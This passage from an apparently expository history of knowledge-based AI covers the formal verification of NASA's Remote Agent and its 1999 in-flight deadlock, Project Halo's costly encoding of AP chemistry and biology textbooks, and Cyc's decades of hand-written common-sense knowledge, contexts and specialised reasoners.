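The method also worked on much larger models. NASA was designing a plant to make rocket fuel from the atmosphere of Mars, and the Livingstone model of it had about 10⁵⁰ states. SMV could check it in less than a minute because it handles sets of states together instead of visiting each state. The condition "valve 1 is closed", for example, stands for every state in which that valve is closed. Every state was also at most three steps from the start, which shortened the search. This kind of search is possible because the models use only a few discrete values, while proofs about continuous motion need other methods.

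Pecheur and Simmons say they aim to verify a model against the real system it represents. But like Preece's checker, SMV couldn't compare the model with the world, so it couldn't reveal that a real valve leaked when closed. Pecheur and Simmons also left Livingstone's reasoning program unchecked, arguing that its users could trust it as C programmers trust their compiler.

A consistent and complete model can still be useless for diagnosis if the spacecraft has too few sensors. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* explains how to check for this. The model checker runs two copies of the model side by side and gives them the same commands. It then searches for a case in which both copies produce the same readings although one has a fault that the other doesn't. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, a broken A1 and a broken M1 can both produce outputs of 10 and 12, so no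 diagnostic program could tell them apart without another measurement. The search took only seconds on large Livingstone models of space vehicles.

Pecheur also describes Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that runs the actual Livingstone diagnostic program against a simulated spacecraft, introduces faults and checks whether the program reports them. NASA researchers applied it to a 535-component model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. Unless the user supplies a different model, the simulator uses the same one as Livingstone, so an error in the model affects both and may go unnoticed, as the omission of the moon could have in Smith's discussion of Thule.

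### Checking the executive

A different group at Ames had checked part of the executive in 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development. The executive runs many tasks at once, and a task often needs a condition, such as the camera being on, to stay true while it runs. A table of locks records this condition so that no other task will turn the camera off.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a model of 500 lines for the model checker SPIN. They checked two properties:

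- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If something that a task has locked stops being true, the task ends, either by itself or because the executive aborts it.

Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification took another week. SPIN's longest runs lasted about 20 seconds. SPIN led the group to five errors, one of which broke the first property and three the second. These four were concurrency errors, which occur only when tasks running at the same time interrupt one another at particular moments. The fifth made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless.

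One of them was in a background process that compares the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. The process sleeps until something changes, and it could miss a change in this way:

1. It compares everything and finds no problem.
2. It checks whether anything changed in the meantime. Nothing did, so it prepares to sleep.
3. Just then a device fails, and the executive sends the signal that should wake the process.
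4. The process isn't asleep yet, so the signal has no effect. The process then goes to sleep without having noticed the failure.

Havelund and colleagues suggested making steps 2 and 4 a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

The executive's programmers thought they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. But the group had simplified the code by hand and hadn't proved that the simplification preserved every error, so although the errors it found in the model were real errors in the code, it could have missed others.

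### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on the morning of May 17, 1999. It made a plan, replanned after a simulated camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the controllers noticed that it had failed to turn the engine off. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, though the spacecraft was in no danger. The controllers used the executive's low-level commands to gather information, then stopped the experiment, which had achieved about 70 per cent of its objectives.

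By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two processes in the executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other before continuing. One of them checked for a new signal and found none, but the signal arrived just before it began to wait. It missed that signal and waited for another, while the second process waited for a reply. Neither could continue, which programmers call a deadlock. According to Bernard and colleagues, this hadn't happened once in thousands of similar opportunities on the ground.

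The code made the same mistake as the background process: it checked for a signal and then waited, without a critical section to keep the two steps together. SPIN had found this pattern two years before the flight, but Havelund and colleagues explain that the deadlock occurred in a different part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 check had ended. That check was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, so nobody extended it to the new code.

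The Ames group then tested whether its tools could have caught the error. On the Friday after the failure, it received the executive's code but not the location of the bug. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a simplified version in Java, and the group's new tool, Java PathFinder, found the deadlock. This is good evidence that model checking can find such errors quickly once someone knows where to look, but weaker evidence that the tool would have found this one unaided, since people in both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997.

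The spacecraft team also wrote a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a shorter experiment. On Friday Remote Agent ran for another six hours and achieved the remaining objectives.

A second problem occurred that day when a message about the ion engine got lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. As a result, Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error turned out to be harmless, but it shows that even with a perfect model, a program can reach a wrong diagnosis if it doesn't receive the observations.

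### What a theory of the hardware leaves out

Livingstone's models covered switches, valves, thrusters and sensors. Even if they had all been true and every diagnosis had followed from them, the engine would still have stayed on. Whether the spacecraft meets its specification also depends on the behaviour of the executive, which was ordinary concurrent code with an ordinary mistake in it. In the notation T ∧ B ⊨ S, the failure was in B, the system's behaviour. Rushby and Crow had found a similar problem in the backpack program, which worked only if the inference engine applied the rules in a certain order.

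The team had concentrated its formal testing on the models and expected to test the reasoning programs and their connections in the process. Bernard and colleagues concluded that validating the models wasn't enough. They thought the original approach was reasonable for code that had gone unchanged through years of use, but the executive also contained newer code. They recommended using formal methods on the reasoning programs, which is expensive but can be worth the expense over many missions. Pecheur and Simmons's comparison with a compiler seems fair only for a program with a similarly long record of unchanged use.

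JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* praised Remote Agent for diagnosing its own problems, which is misleading in the case of the deadlock, because people on the ground found it. A spare computer running the same software would not have been a reliable remedy either. Menzies and Pecheur (2004) point out in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* that hardware parts wear out or get damaged, while software fails almost entirely because of design errors, and a copy has the same errors. The assumption that makes single faults the most likely explanation in Reiter's circuit therefore doesn't hold for copies of a program.

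The hardware faults in the experiment were also simulated. The team couldn't count on anything breaking at the right time, so it fed Remote Agent false sensor readings that matched the failures it wanted to demonstrate. Livingstone handled these correctly, which shows that it could run on a spacecraft and reason from its models there. But the experiment didn't test whether a real stuck valve would have produced the readings the team expected.

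The planner had the most problems before the flight, with 233 of the project's 580 problem reports. About 45 per cent of those 233 concerned its model. Many problems appeared only in the last four months, and in most of these the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in the time allowed. The tests had assumed, for example, that the spacecraft's turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour.

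The explicit model helped the team choose which times to test. Remote Agent might have needed a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day experiment, far too many to test. The team used the model to identify 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at only about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times. The team then prepared a procedure in case the planner failed.

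### The cost of models, and what became of Livingstone

Remote Agent cost about $8 million, including an early prototype and the work on Deep Space One. Bernard and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the models, but they describe getting the knowledge for them as a bottleneck, as it had been for MYCIN, so having a designer to ask evidently doesn't make this easy. The team divided its work by program, so three groups each modelled the same hardware for their own part of Remote Agent. Anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent controlled the camera had to ask three people. Parts of a model also sometimes relied on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down.

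The simple, qualitative form of the models did help. Livingstone's models needed no changes for about a year and a half after April 1997, while engineers were still learning details of the spacecraft. But even a small late change required careful analysis and new tests. In some cases the team left a model as it was and made an operating rule to avoid the situation the model didn't handle.

In 2004 NASA tried a successor, Livingstone 2, on the Earth Observing One satellite. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that it monitored the satellite's instruments and the steps in taking images. Hayden acknowledged in *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* that this was easier than monitoring all of a spacecraft's critical systems. The faults were again simulated, and the one-year project cost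 more than $500,000, according to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004).

NASA had also planned to fly Livingstone on the X-34 and X-37 experimental vehicles, but the X-37 experiment lost its funding. Livingstone and its successor flew only as experiments, and no project adopted them for regular operations in the years that followed. James Kurien, who had worked on Remote Agent, later looked into why. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and R-Moreno (2010) wrote that the benefits in the field hadn't matched their expectations. Ron Garret, another member of the Remote Agent team, called the experiment a technological success but a "political disaster" in *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), and said that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since.

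Those assessments are more than a decade old, and spacecraft software may have changed since, but researchers still use Reiter's theory. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines conflicts much as Reiter did and obtains diagnoses from their hitting sets.

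## Project Halo: encoding a chemistry textbook

Remote Agent's builders found that getting knowledge from the spacecraft's designers was slow. A chemistry textbook should be easier to encode, because chemists already agree on most of the theory and it is written down. Project Halo measured how much work the encoding still takes. Vulcan, a company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, sponsored the project and wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new science questions and explain its answers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) says the project began in 2002 with a six-month pilot, in which three teams encoded the same part of a textbook and then ran their programs on an unseen exam.

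### Seventy pages and an exam

The teams came from SRI International (with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin), the American company Cycorp, and the German company Ontoprise. Cycorp already had a large knowledge base of common sense. Each team had four months and, according to the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, about the same funding. The text was about 70 pages on calculating quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium. It was part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, which American high-school students can take for college credit.

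*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) describes the test. Vulcan locked the finished programs away before releasing 100 questions. Fifty were multiple choice, 25 needed detailed answers, and 25 were free-form questions meant to push the programs beyond their abilities. Many had several parts, so there were 168 items to mark. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, and a panel checked the translations against the English. Each program had to print an answer and an explanation, and three chemists marked both.

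| Team | Marks for answers | Marks for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 49% | 36% |
| Ontoprise | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | 37% | 24% |

SRI's program got 70 per cent of the marks for multiple-choice answers, 42 per cent for detailed ones and 35 per cent for free-form ones. Its total corresponds to about a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, which earns credit at some good universities. The comparison is rough because the pilot covered only part of the syllabus and its questions only resembled real AP questions.

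Greaves, in *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a talk given for Vulcan, puts the cost at around $10,000 per page for each team, or roughly $700,000 for the 70 pages. SRI's team spent 28 person-months:

- 4 on designing how to represent things such as reactions and solutions
- 6 on having chemists condense the 70 pages into a 35-page list of laws and terms
- 15 on encoding that list
- 3 on writing the explanations

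The finished knowledge base had about 150 laws and 65 terms, and a single law sometimes needed up to 40 rules. The chemists' six months of work is surprising because the theory was already in print, but experts still had to restate it before engineers could encode it.

### Two solutions in a beaker

One exam question concerned mixing solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide. Both are ionic compounds, made of positively and negatively charged particles called ions. SRI's program used three laws:

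- Two ionic compounds react by swapping partners, which chemists call metathesis.
- A table in the textbook shows which ionic compounds dissolve in water.
- A product that doesn't dissolve forms a solid, called a precipitate.

It reached its answer as follows:

1. Nickel nitrate, Ni(NO₃)₂, and sodium hydroxide, NaOH, are both ionic, so this is a metathesis reaction.
2. Nickel pairs with hydroxide and sodium with nitrate, so the products are Ni(OH)₂ and NaNO₃.
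3. According to the table, Ni(OH)₂ is insoluble, so it is a precipitate.
4. The correct option is therefore "nickel hydroxide will precipitate".

The program printed these steps in English, and a chemist who reads them closely can find things that the laws leave out. The chemists' version of the first law doesn't give the proportions in which the ions combine. Nickel takes two hydroxides because its charge is +2 and each hydroxide's is −1, and a student already knows that the charges must cancel. The encoded definition also classifies every reaction between two ionic compounds as a metathesis reaction. Potassium permanganate and iron(II) sulphate are both ionic, but in acid they react by transferring electrons.

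The last step has a subtler gap. Another option was "nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate will be produced", which is almost exactly what the program had concluded in step 2. A chemist would reject that option because the sodium and nitrate ions were in the water from the start and stay there as separate ions, but the printed derivation doesn't include this reason. Someone who saw only the letter of the chosen option couldn't have noticed the omission.

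### Which formula applies

Calculating the acidity of a solution also depends on conditions that a textbook may leave to the reader. Acidity is measured by pH, which is −log₁₀[H⁺], where [H⁺] is the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre. Let C be the concentration of the acid. A strong acid splits up almost completely in water, so [H⁺] ≈ C. A weak acid splits up only partly, and students usually calculate

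[H⁺] ≈ √(KₐC)

where Kₐ measures how readily the acid splits up. Before using either formula, the program has to know whether the acid is strong. Students often learn a short list of strong acids by heart, and an encoder has to enter such a list or choose a cut-off. SRI's program had a rule that strong acids and bases are "strong electrolytes", and a law that gave strong electrolytes the maximum possible concentration of ions.

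The formula for weak acids has a further condition. One exam question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, with Kₐ = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and C = 10⁻⁵, and whether the value was acceptable. The usual formula gives

[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4

A pH above 7 is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline. The formula has ignored the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself, which normally don't matter but here outnumber those from the phenol. Adding the constant for water, 10⁻¹⁴, gives

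[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ + 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, so pH ≈ 6.97

All three programs did badly on this question. The Texas group found it intriguing that the programs couldn't solve a problem and then reflect on their own reasoning. That ability would have helped, but a simpler remedy is to encode the formula with the condition that KₐC must be much larger than 10⁻¹⁴. Somebody has to think of that condition first. Without it, a program can derive an incorrect pH of 7.4 through valid logic.

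### Where the marks went

The three teams agreed on a list of failure types so that they could compare their programs' mistakes. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) report in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* that this exposed several problems shared by all three programs, though the list needed finer and more precise categories. Greaves attributes most of the failures to modelling errors by contractors who didn't know enough chemistry, so the main trouble was in the knowledge bases, more than in the inference engines or the translated questions.

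Barker and colleagues give two examples from SRI's program. Its engineers had unwittingly stated that only positive ions can be Lewis acids, which are substances that accept a pair of electrons. This is false, since neutral molecules such as boron trifluoride can be Lewis acids too. The engineers had also assumed that any question requiring an ionic equation was about chemicals in solution, but the exam included one about a chemical heated to 300 °C.

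The program lost other marks because of limits in its reasoning. One question asked for the difference between the two 3s in 3HNO₃. The first counts molecules, and the second counts oxygen atoms within each molecule. The knowledge base treated them as different concepts, but the program couldn't describe how its concepts differed. The engineers might have written the comparison into the translated question, but that could have broken the rule that translations stay faithful to the English.

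Translation was unlikely to go wrong in the pilot, because specialists did it by hand and a panel checked their work. It is harder for users without such training. A later Halo study, *Capturing a Taxonomy of Failures During Automatic Interpretation of Questions*, catalogued what went wrong with questions these users posed.

In the mistake about Lewis acids, the encoded knowledge base didn't match the textbook. None of the three questions from the start covers this kind of error. A sound program can guarantee that an answer follows from the knowledge base, but a student wants to know whether it follows from the textbook. Even if the textbook is true and every inference is valid, the answer can be false if the knowledge base misstates the textbook. No program can prove that the two match while the textbook is written in English, so a person who knows chemistry has to compare them.

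### Scientists as encoders

In 2004 Vulcan began a second phase to build tools that would let scientists do the encoding themselves. The best of these was AURA, from SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing. A biologist using AURA highlights a passage in an electronic textbook and draws a diagram of its content. To encode the statement that eukaryotic cells have a nucleus, for example, the biologist links "eukaryotic cell" to "nucleus" with the relation "has part". If the biologist also marks having a nucleus as sufficient for a cell to be eukaryotic, AURA produces the rule that a cell is eukaryotic if and only if it has a nucleus.

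A different person then asks the questions, in a simplified English that AURA can translate into logic. A typical physics problem is how far a car travels while it accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds. The user types this as several short sentences ("A car is driving", and so on), and AURA works out the acceleration and then the distance:

a = (25 − 12) / 6 ≈ 2.2 m/s²

s = 12 × 6 + ½ × a × 6² = 111 m

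Neither the question nor its simplified version specifies that the acceleration is constant. AURA treated it as constant, and its explanation described the drive as "motion with constant acceleration", so a reader could see the assumption and object to it.

Gunning and colleagues report that an outside company evaluated AURA in 2008 and 2009, using 44 pages of biology, 67 of chemistry and 78 of physics. Scientists who had worked with AURA's developers for months encoded the pages first. On all the unseen questions, their knowledge bases scored 47 per cent in biology, roughly 40 per cent in physics and only 18 per cent in chemistry. The chemist had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the practice questions, and AURA had no way to enter step-by-step procedures, which some questions required.

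Newly trained scientists, with 20 hours of instruction, then encoded the same pages. For the comparison, the evaluators used 50 questions per subject that suited AURA's abilities, so these scores are flattering. In biology the result depended heavily on time:

| Who encoded the biology pages | Hours of encoding | Score on chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced AURA user | about 600 | 76% |
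| Experienced AURA user, limited time | 120 | 60% |
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| The same biologist, after more work | 300 | 60% |

The last two rows come from a single newcomer, one of the better ones, who said the extra time had helped them understand AURA much better. Gunning and colleagues admit that the scores are an upper bound, because the people asking the questions also knew the right answers and could rephrase a question until AURA produced them.

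A team of three biologists trained by an organisation in India scored 75 per cent on all the unseen biology questions, while SRI's own expert scored 47. The team spent some 360 hours, about as much as three newcomers had spent in total. That is about 8 hours per page, compared with about 14 for the SRI expert and something like 65 for SRI's chemistry pilot, which took 28 person-months. But the subjects differ, and the AURA figures leave out the years spent building the tool and its library of general concepts, so the time saved is smaller than these figures suggest. No knowledge base scored much above 80 per cent, even on questions its encoder had seen in advance.

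Scientists can also encode things that aren't quite true. The rule about nuclei is wrong for mature human red blood cells, which are eukaryotic but have lost their nucleus. Chaudhri (2015) acknowledges in *Achieving Intelligence Using Prototypes, Composition, and Analogy* that exceptions are frequent in biology and that AURA couldn't capture them. The published diagram of free fall gives one equation as v² = u²t + 2gh, where the t doesn't belong. This may be only a drawing error, but if it were in the knowledge base, tests with objects dropped from rest would never reveal it, because u is then zero.

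### Unsound guesses and slow proofs

AURA's conclusions didn't always follow logically from what the scientists had entered. Suppose one diagram shows that every cell has a chromosome, and another that every eukaryotic cell has a eukaryotic chromosome. Both diagrams apply to a eukaryotic cell, but logic alone doesn't determine whether they describe the same chromosome or two different ones. Asking scientists to decide every such case would have made encoding very tedious, so AURA used a rough rule that treated two things as the same if their types matched or if one type was a special case of the other.

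This usually worked, but Chaudhri describes a case where it didn't. A polar amino acid is both a polar molecule and an amino acid. AURA's description of polar molecules includes two atoms joined by a certain bond, and its description of amino acids includes carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. AURA matched the two unnamed atoms to two of the four named ones, with no basis for choosing which, and got the structure wrong. The biologists could see the mistake but couldn't override it.

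Reasoning with these diagrams is also undecidable. AURA limited how deep each search could go, so it could miss answers that followed from the knowledge base. Many questions took as long as 30 minutes, and many failed even though the knowledge base contained the necessary knowledge. AURA was thus neither sound nor complete, a tradeoff made so that biologists could use it.

### Derivations and explanations

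SRI's pilot program recorded the rules behind every fact it derived, but the chemists instead read English templates that an engineer had written by hand for each rule. Barker and colleagues concede that nothing in the program ensured that a template matched its rule. XPLAIN had avoided this problem by deriving both from the same facts. Cycorp's program generated its English automatically from the proof, so its explanations stayed closer to the reasoning, but some ran to more than 16 pages and the chemists disliked them. Neither program gave the chemists an explanation that was both readable and a reliable record of the proof.

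Vulcan and SRI then built an electronic biology textbook, Inquire, on top of AURA. In an initial experiment reported in *Inquire Biology* (Chaudhri, Cheng and colleagues, 2013), community-college students who used it outperformed students who used the printed book or an ordinary e-book. Chaudhri dates the work on AURA from 2003 to 2013 and mentions difficulties in turning the textbook into a commercial product. By then it had competition from OpenStax Tutor, a machine-learning project at Rice University. Communications of the ACM reported that OpenStax Tutor relied on far less human labour, though its developer didn't expect it to match a specialised team immediately.

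Language models have since removed most of the reason to encode a textbook to pass an exam. They take AP questions in ordinary English, without translation into logic, and do far better than the pilot's programs did. They can also write out their working for a chemist to check line by line, but that working may not be what produced the answer. A right answer can also come with bad reasons, as Oh and colleagues found when models diagnosed ECGs correctly without being able to point to the evidence. If a chemist finds a false claim about Lewis acids in a model's working, they can't correct it by changing a single sentence inside the model. SRI's engineers, by contrast, could find the statement in their knowledge base, change it, and rerun all their test cases, as they did every day.

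## Cyc: forty years of encoding common sense

MYCIN's rule about alcoholism relied on the unstated assumption that children don't drink. Medical textbooks can leave this out because readers already know it, just as chemistry books don't mention that a liquid stays in its beaker until someone tips it. A domain theory relies on many facts like these, and a program that works from the theory will lack them unless somebody adds them. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write such facts down by hand. The result is Cyc, a knowledge base that grew for about forty years. Its owner, Cycorp, was one of the three teams in Project Halo's chemistry test.

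### The white space in an encyclopedia

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of what the project had to encode. People have to be awake to eat. You can usually see someone's nose, but not their heart. Half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Telling another adult any of this would be confusing or insulting, so it hardly ever appears in print.

A program needs common sense even to read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If "feared" changes to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Lenat argued that a program couldn't learn common sense from text because it would need common sense to understand the text. He planned for people to write about a million statements by hand, so that from the mid-1990s Cyc could learn the rest largely by reading.

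According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the first plan was to encode 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with whatever a reader must already know to follow them. The team soon decided that encoding this background knowledge was the real job. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff took a random sentence, such as one about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", and looked for what the writer had left unsaid. The head must be the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. Someone then generalised this to "animals have heads" and added that a thing with a head normally has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and so on.

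Cyc's first funding came from a research consortium that American technology companies had formed to compete with Japan, according to Stanford Magazine. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *CYC*, puts the initial budget at $50 million. Cycorp became a separate company in 1994, and contracts with government and business have funded it since. *Cyc*, Liu's critical history from 2025, adds up the cost of the whole project.

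| Date | Size | Effort or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 1 million statements, 100,000 concepts | about 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2012 | public version: 2 million statements, 239,000 concepts | – | Davis |
| 2016 | research version: 5 million statements, 500,000 concepts | – | Davis |
| 2023 | tens of millions of statements | 2,000 person-years | Lenat and Marcus |
| 2025 | 30 million statements | $200 million | Liu |

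The public and research versions were only parts of Cyc. If a person-year is about 2,000 hours, the totals come to roughly eight minutes of work per statement.

### Contexts and defaults

Cyc's statements are in a logical language called CycL. English hides distinctions that a program has to get right. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, but all Swedes share one king and they don't share one mother. In logic the difference is plain:

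∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → King(x, y))

∀y ∃x (Swede(y) → Mother(x, y))

The first formula has one x for all Swedes, and the second allows a different x for each. CycL is also a higher-order language, so it can make general statements about relations themselves. For example, if x is inside y and y is inside z, then x is inside z, and a single CycL statement covers every relation that works this way. CycL can also express what one country believes another country wants.

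Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, but you can't see their nose in total darkness, and you may see their heart during surgery. Cyc therefore places each statement in one or more contexts, or "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. The statement that you can see a person's nose belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, and "you can't see anything" belongs to one that assumes darkness. The two would contradict each other if they were in the same context. Similarly, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

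Within a context, Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish at home. But he lives in Vitoria, where they say most people speak Basque at home, so Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque. The team first gave each statement a numerical certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but Lenat reports that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

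### A smile in six steps

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Lenat and Marcus answer this with six statements of common sense:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. If you see an event, you know what happened and who did it.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
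6. When something makes you happy, you smile.

From 1 and 2, the person loves the girl. From 3, the person knows that she has walked, which by 4 is an accomplishment. By 5 the person is happy, and by 6 the person smiles. Cyc's program reaches the same result by assuming that the person isn't smiling and deriving a contradiction.

These six statements are enough for a human reader, but a machine needs others that even Lenat and Marcus, who encode common sense professionally, left out. Their formula for statement 2 uses the relation "parent", while statement 1 produces "child", so another statement has to connect the two. The description of the scene says only that the girl hasn't walked before, and another statement must identify this with taking one's first step. Because the question is whether the person smiles *during* the event, the machine also has to establish that the happiness begins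 before the step is over.

### What stays the same, and what could go wrong

Suppose the girl walks from the sofa to the window. The sofa is still where it was, and she is still her parent's daughter. Neither fact follows from a description that lists only what the walk changed. An encoder could add "walking doesn't move sofas" and "walking doesn't change who your parents are", but with 100 kinds of action and 100 properties, there could be nearly 10,000 such statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

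Raymond Reiter, whose theory of diagnosis came up in connection with Deep Space One, later found a much shorter way to write them. For a property P and an action a:

P holds after a ⇔ a makes P true, or (P held before a, and a doesn't make P false)

This takes one statement per property, so 100 instead of 10,000, but somebody has to list every action that can make P true or false. That is feasible for a valve but harder for an everyday object like a sofa, because removal men, floods and dogs can all affect it.

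The qualification problem is the same difficulty in a rule's conditions. In McCarthy's example, turning the key starts a car unless the battery is dead, the tank is empty, there is a potato in the tailpipe, or any of countless other things is wrong. Similarly, the parent might not smile because they are holding nails between their teeth, or because the girl is walking towards an open staircase. In Cyc, an encoder states the rule as a default and adds exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. For example, teachers mostly sit, but gym teachers don't, unless they have a broken leg. The encoder doesn't have to list every exception in advance, but Cyc will still draw the wrong conclusion in any exceptional case that nobody has thought of.

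Encoders must also choose how general to make each rule. An encoder who starts with "different horses don't share a leg" can usefully widen it to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", although semi-detached houses, which share a wall, are an exception. Widening it again to all properties would be wrong, since two objects can have the same owner. A well-chosen generalisation saves a lot of work. For 10,000 kinds of living thing, there are on the order of 100 million statements like "no moose is a mouse". Cyc covers them with the biologists' family tree and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

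The wrong level can lead to odd results. Liu retells a story from the early years in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted. The encoders had stated that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### An expressive language and a slow prover

The more a language can express, the harder it is to reason with. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that even a small addition to a language can make reasoning much harder. They studied a simple language for describing categories, with descriptions such as "a person all of whose children are doctors". A program can quickly decide whether one description in this language is a special case of another. If the language also allows descriptions like "a person all of whose *male* children are doctors", the time needed can grow explosively with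 the length of the descriptions, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

In ordinary first-order logic, a program can eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms, but if the statement doesn't follow, the program may search forever. In full higher-order logic, no program can find everything that follows. Inference in a language as expressive as CycL therefore can't be complete, and Lenat had given up completeness by 1995.

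According to *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023), Lenat seems at first to have seen the search for correct inferences as the main problem. The team eventually solved it by writing many specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of question. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of "located in" links. A specialised reasoner stores all the consequences of those links beforehand and looks up the answer in one step, which is another form of compilation. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

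The general prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect they report is that Cyc sometimes runs a bit faster. This was sensible engineering, but it means that when Cyc finds no answer, the user can't conclude that none follows from the knowledge base.

### McDermott's change of mind

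Drew McDermott of Yale had worked for years on logics for common sense. He and Steve Hanks examined the idea that a program could handle the frame problem by assuming that things stay as they are whenever possible. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. The logics they tried allowed two outcomes. Either the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, or it somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each outcome has one unexpected change, so the assumption doesn't favour the sensible one.

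In 1987 McDermott published *A Critique of Pure Reason*, an attack on the whole programme of writing common sense down in logic first and worrying about programs later. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If no program uses the axioms yet, the only way to test them is to see what follows from them by deduction.
2. That is a good test only if a large part of everyday thinking is deduction, or close to it.
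3. It isn't. A doctor who goes from symptoms to a disease, or a traveller who makes a plan, reaches conclusions that the premises don't guarantee.
4. The axioms could therefore pass the test and still be useless for most thinking, so researchers have to write the programs too.

Defenders of logic replied that a program can use logical statements in ways other than deduction. Reiter's theory of diagnosis, published the same year, supports them. A diagnosis doesn't follow from the observations, but logic still defines exactly what counts as a diagnosis. They could also point out that if knowledge has no meaning apart from a particular program, nobody can check it without studying the program. Rushby and Crow had this problem with the astronaut's backpack.

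In practice, Cyc's team conceded part of McDermott's case. They built reasoners alongside the axioms from the start, and by 1995 Lenat described Cyc's reasoning as argumentation rather than strict logic. The second step of McDermott's critique seems right about common sense, but it applies less to systems such as the ice lamp, where deduction from the theory is what the engineer wants.

### What an audit trail can establish

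In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models lack Cyc's ability to list every step of an argument, together with the origin of every fact and rule in it. When a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a convincing journal article that didn't exist. Lenat and Marcus say that if a user keeps asking why, a trustworthy system's explanations should end at first principles and accepted facts. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) makes a similar sales pitch, that machine learning can't explain its results.

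An audit trail makes mistakes easier to correct, as in Project Halo, but it shows only why Cyc drew a conclusion, not whether the statements behind it are true. Most of those statements are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result "a strong argument" rather than a proof, and they warn about long chains. They also say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each of 100 steps independently held 99 per cent of the time, all of them would hold at once only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but a reader who found each step convincing would be far too confident in it.

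Combining the statements may also produce errors. Davis thinks that nearly all of them are probably true taken singly, but suspects that different encoders used the same symbol in slightly different senses. Suppose one encoder counts stepparents as parents and records that Ann, Tom's stepmother, is his parent. Another uses "parent" only for biological parents and writes that a child inherits genes from each parent. Cyc could then conclude that Tom has inherited genes from Ann. The trail would not show the error, because both statements have a named source and are true as their encoders meant them.

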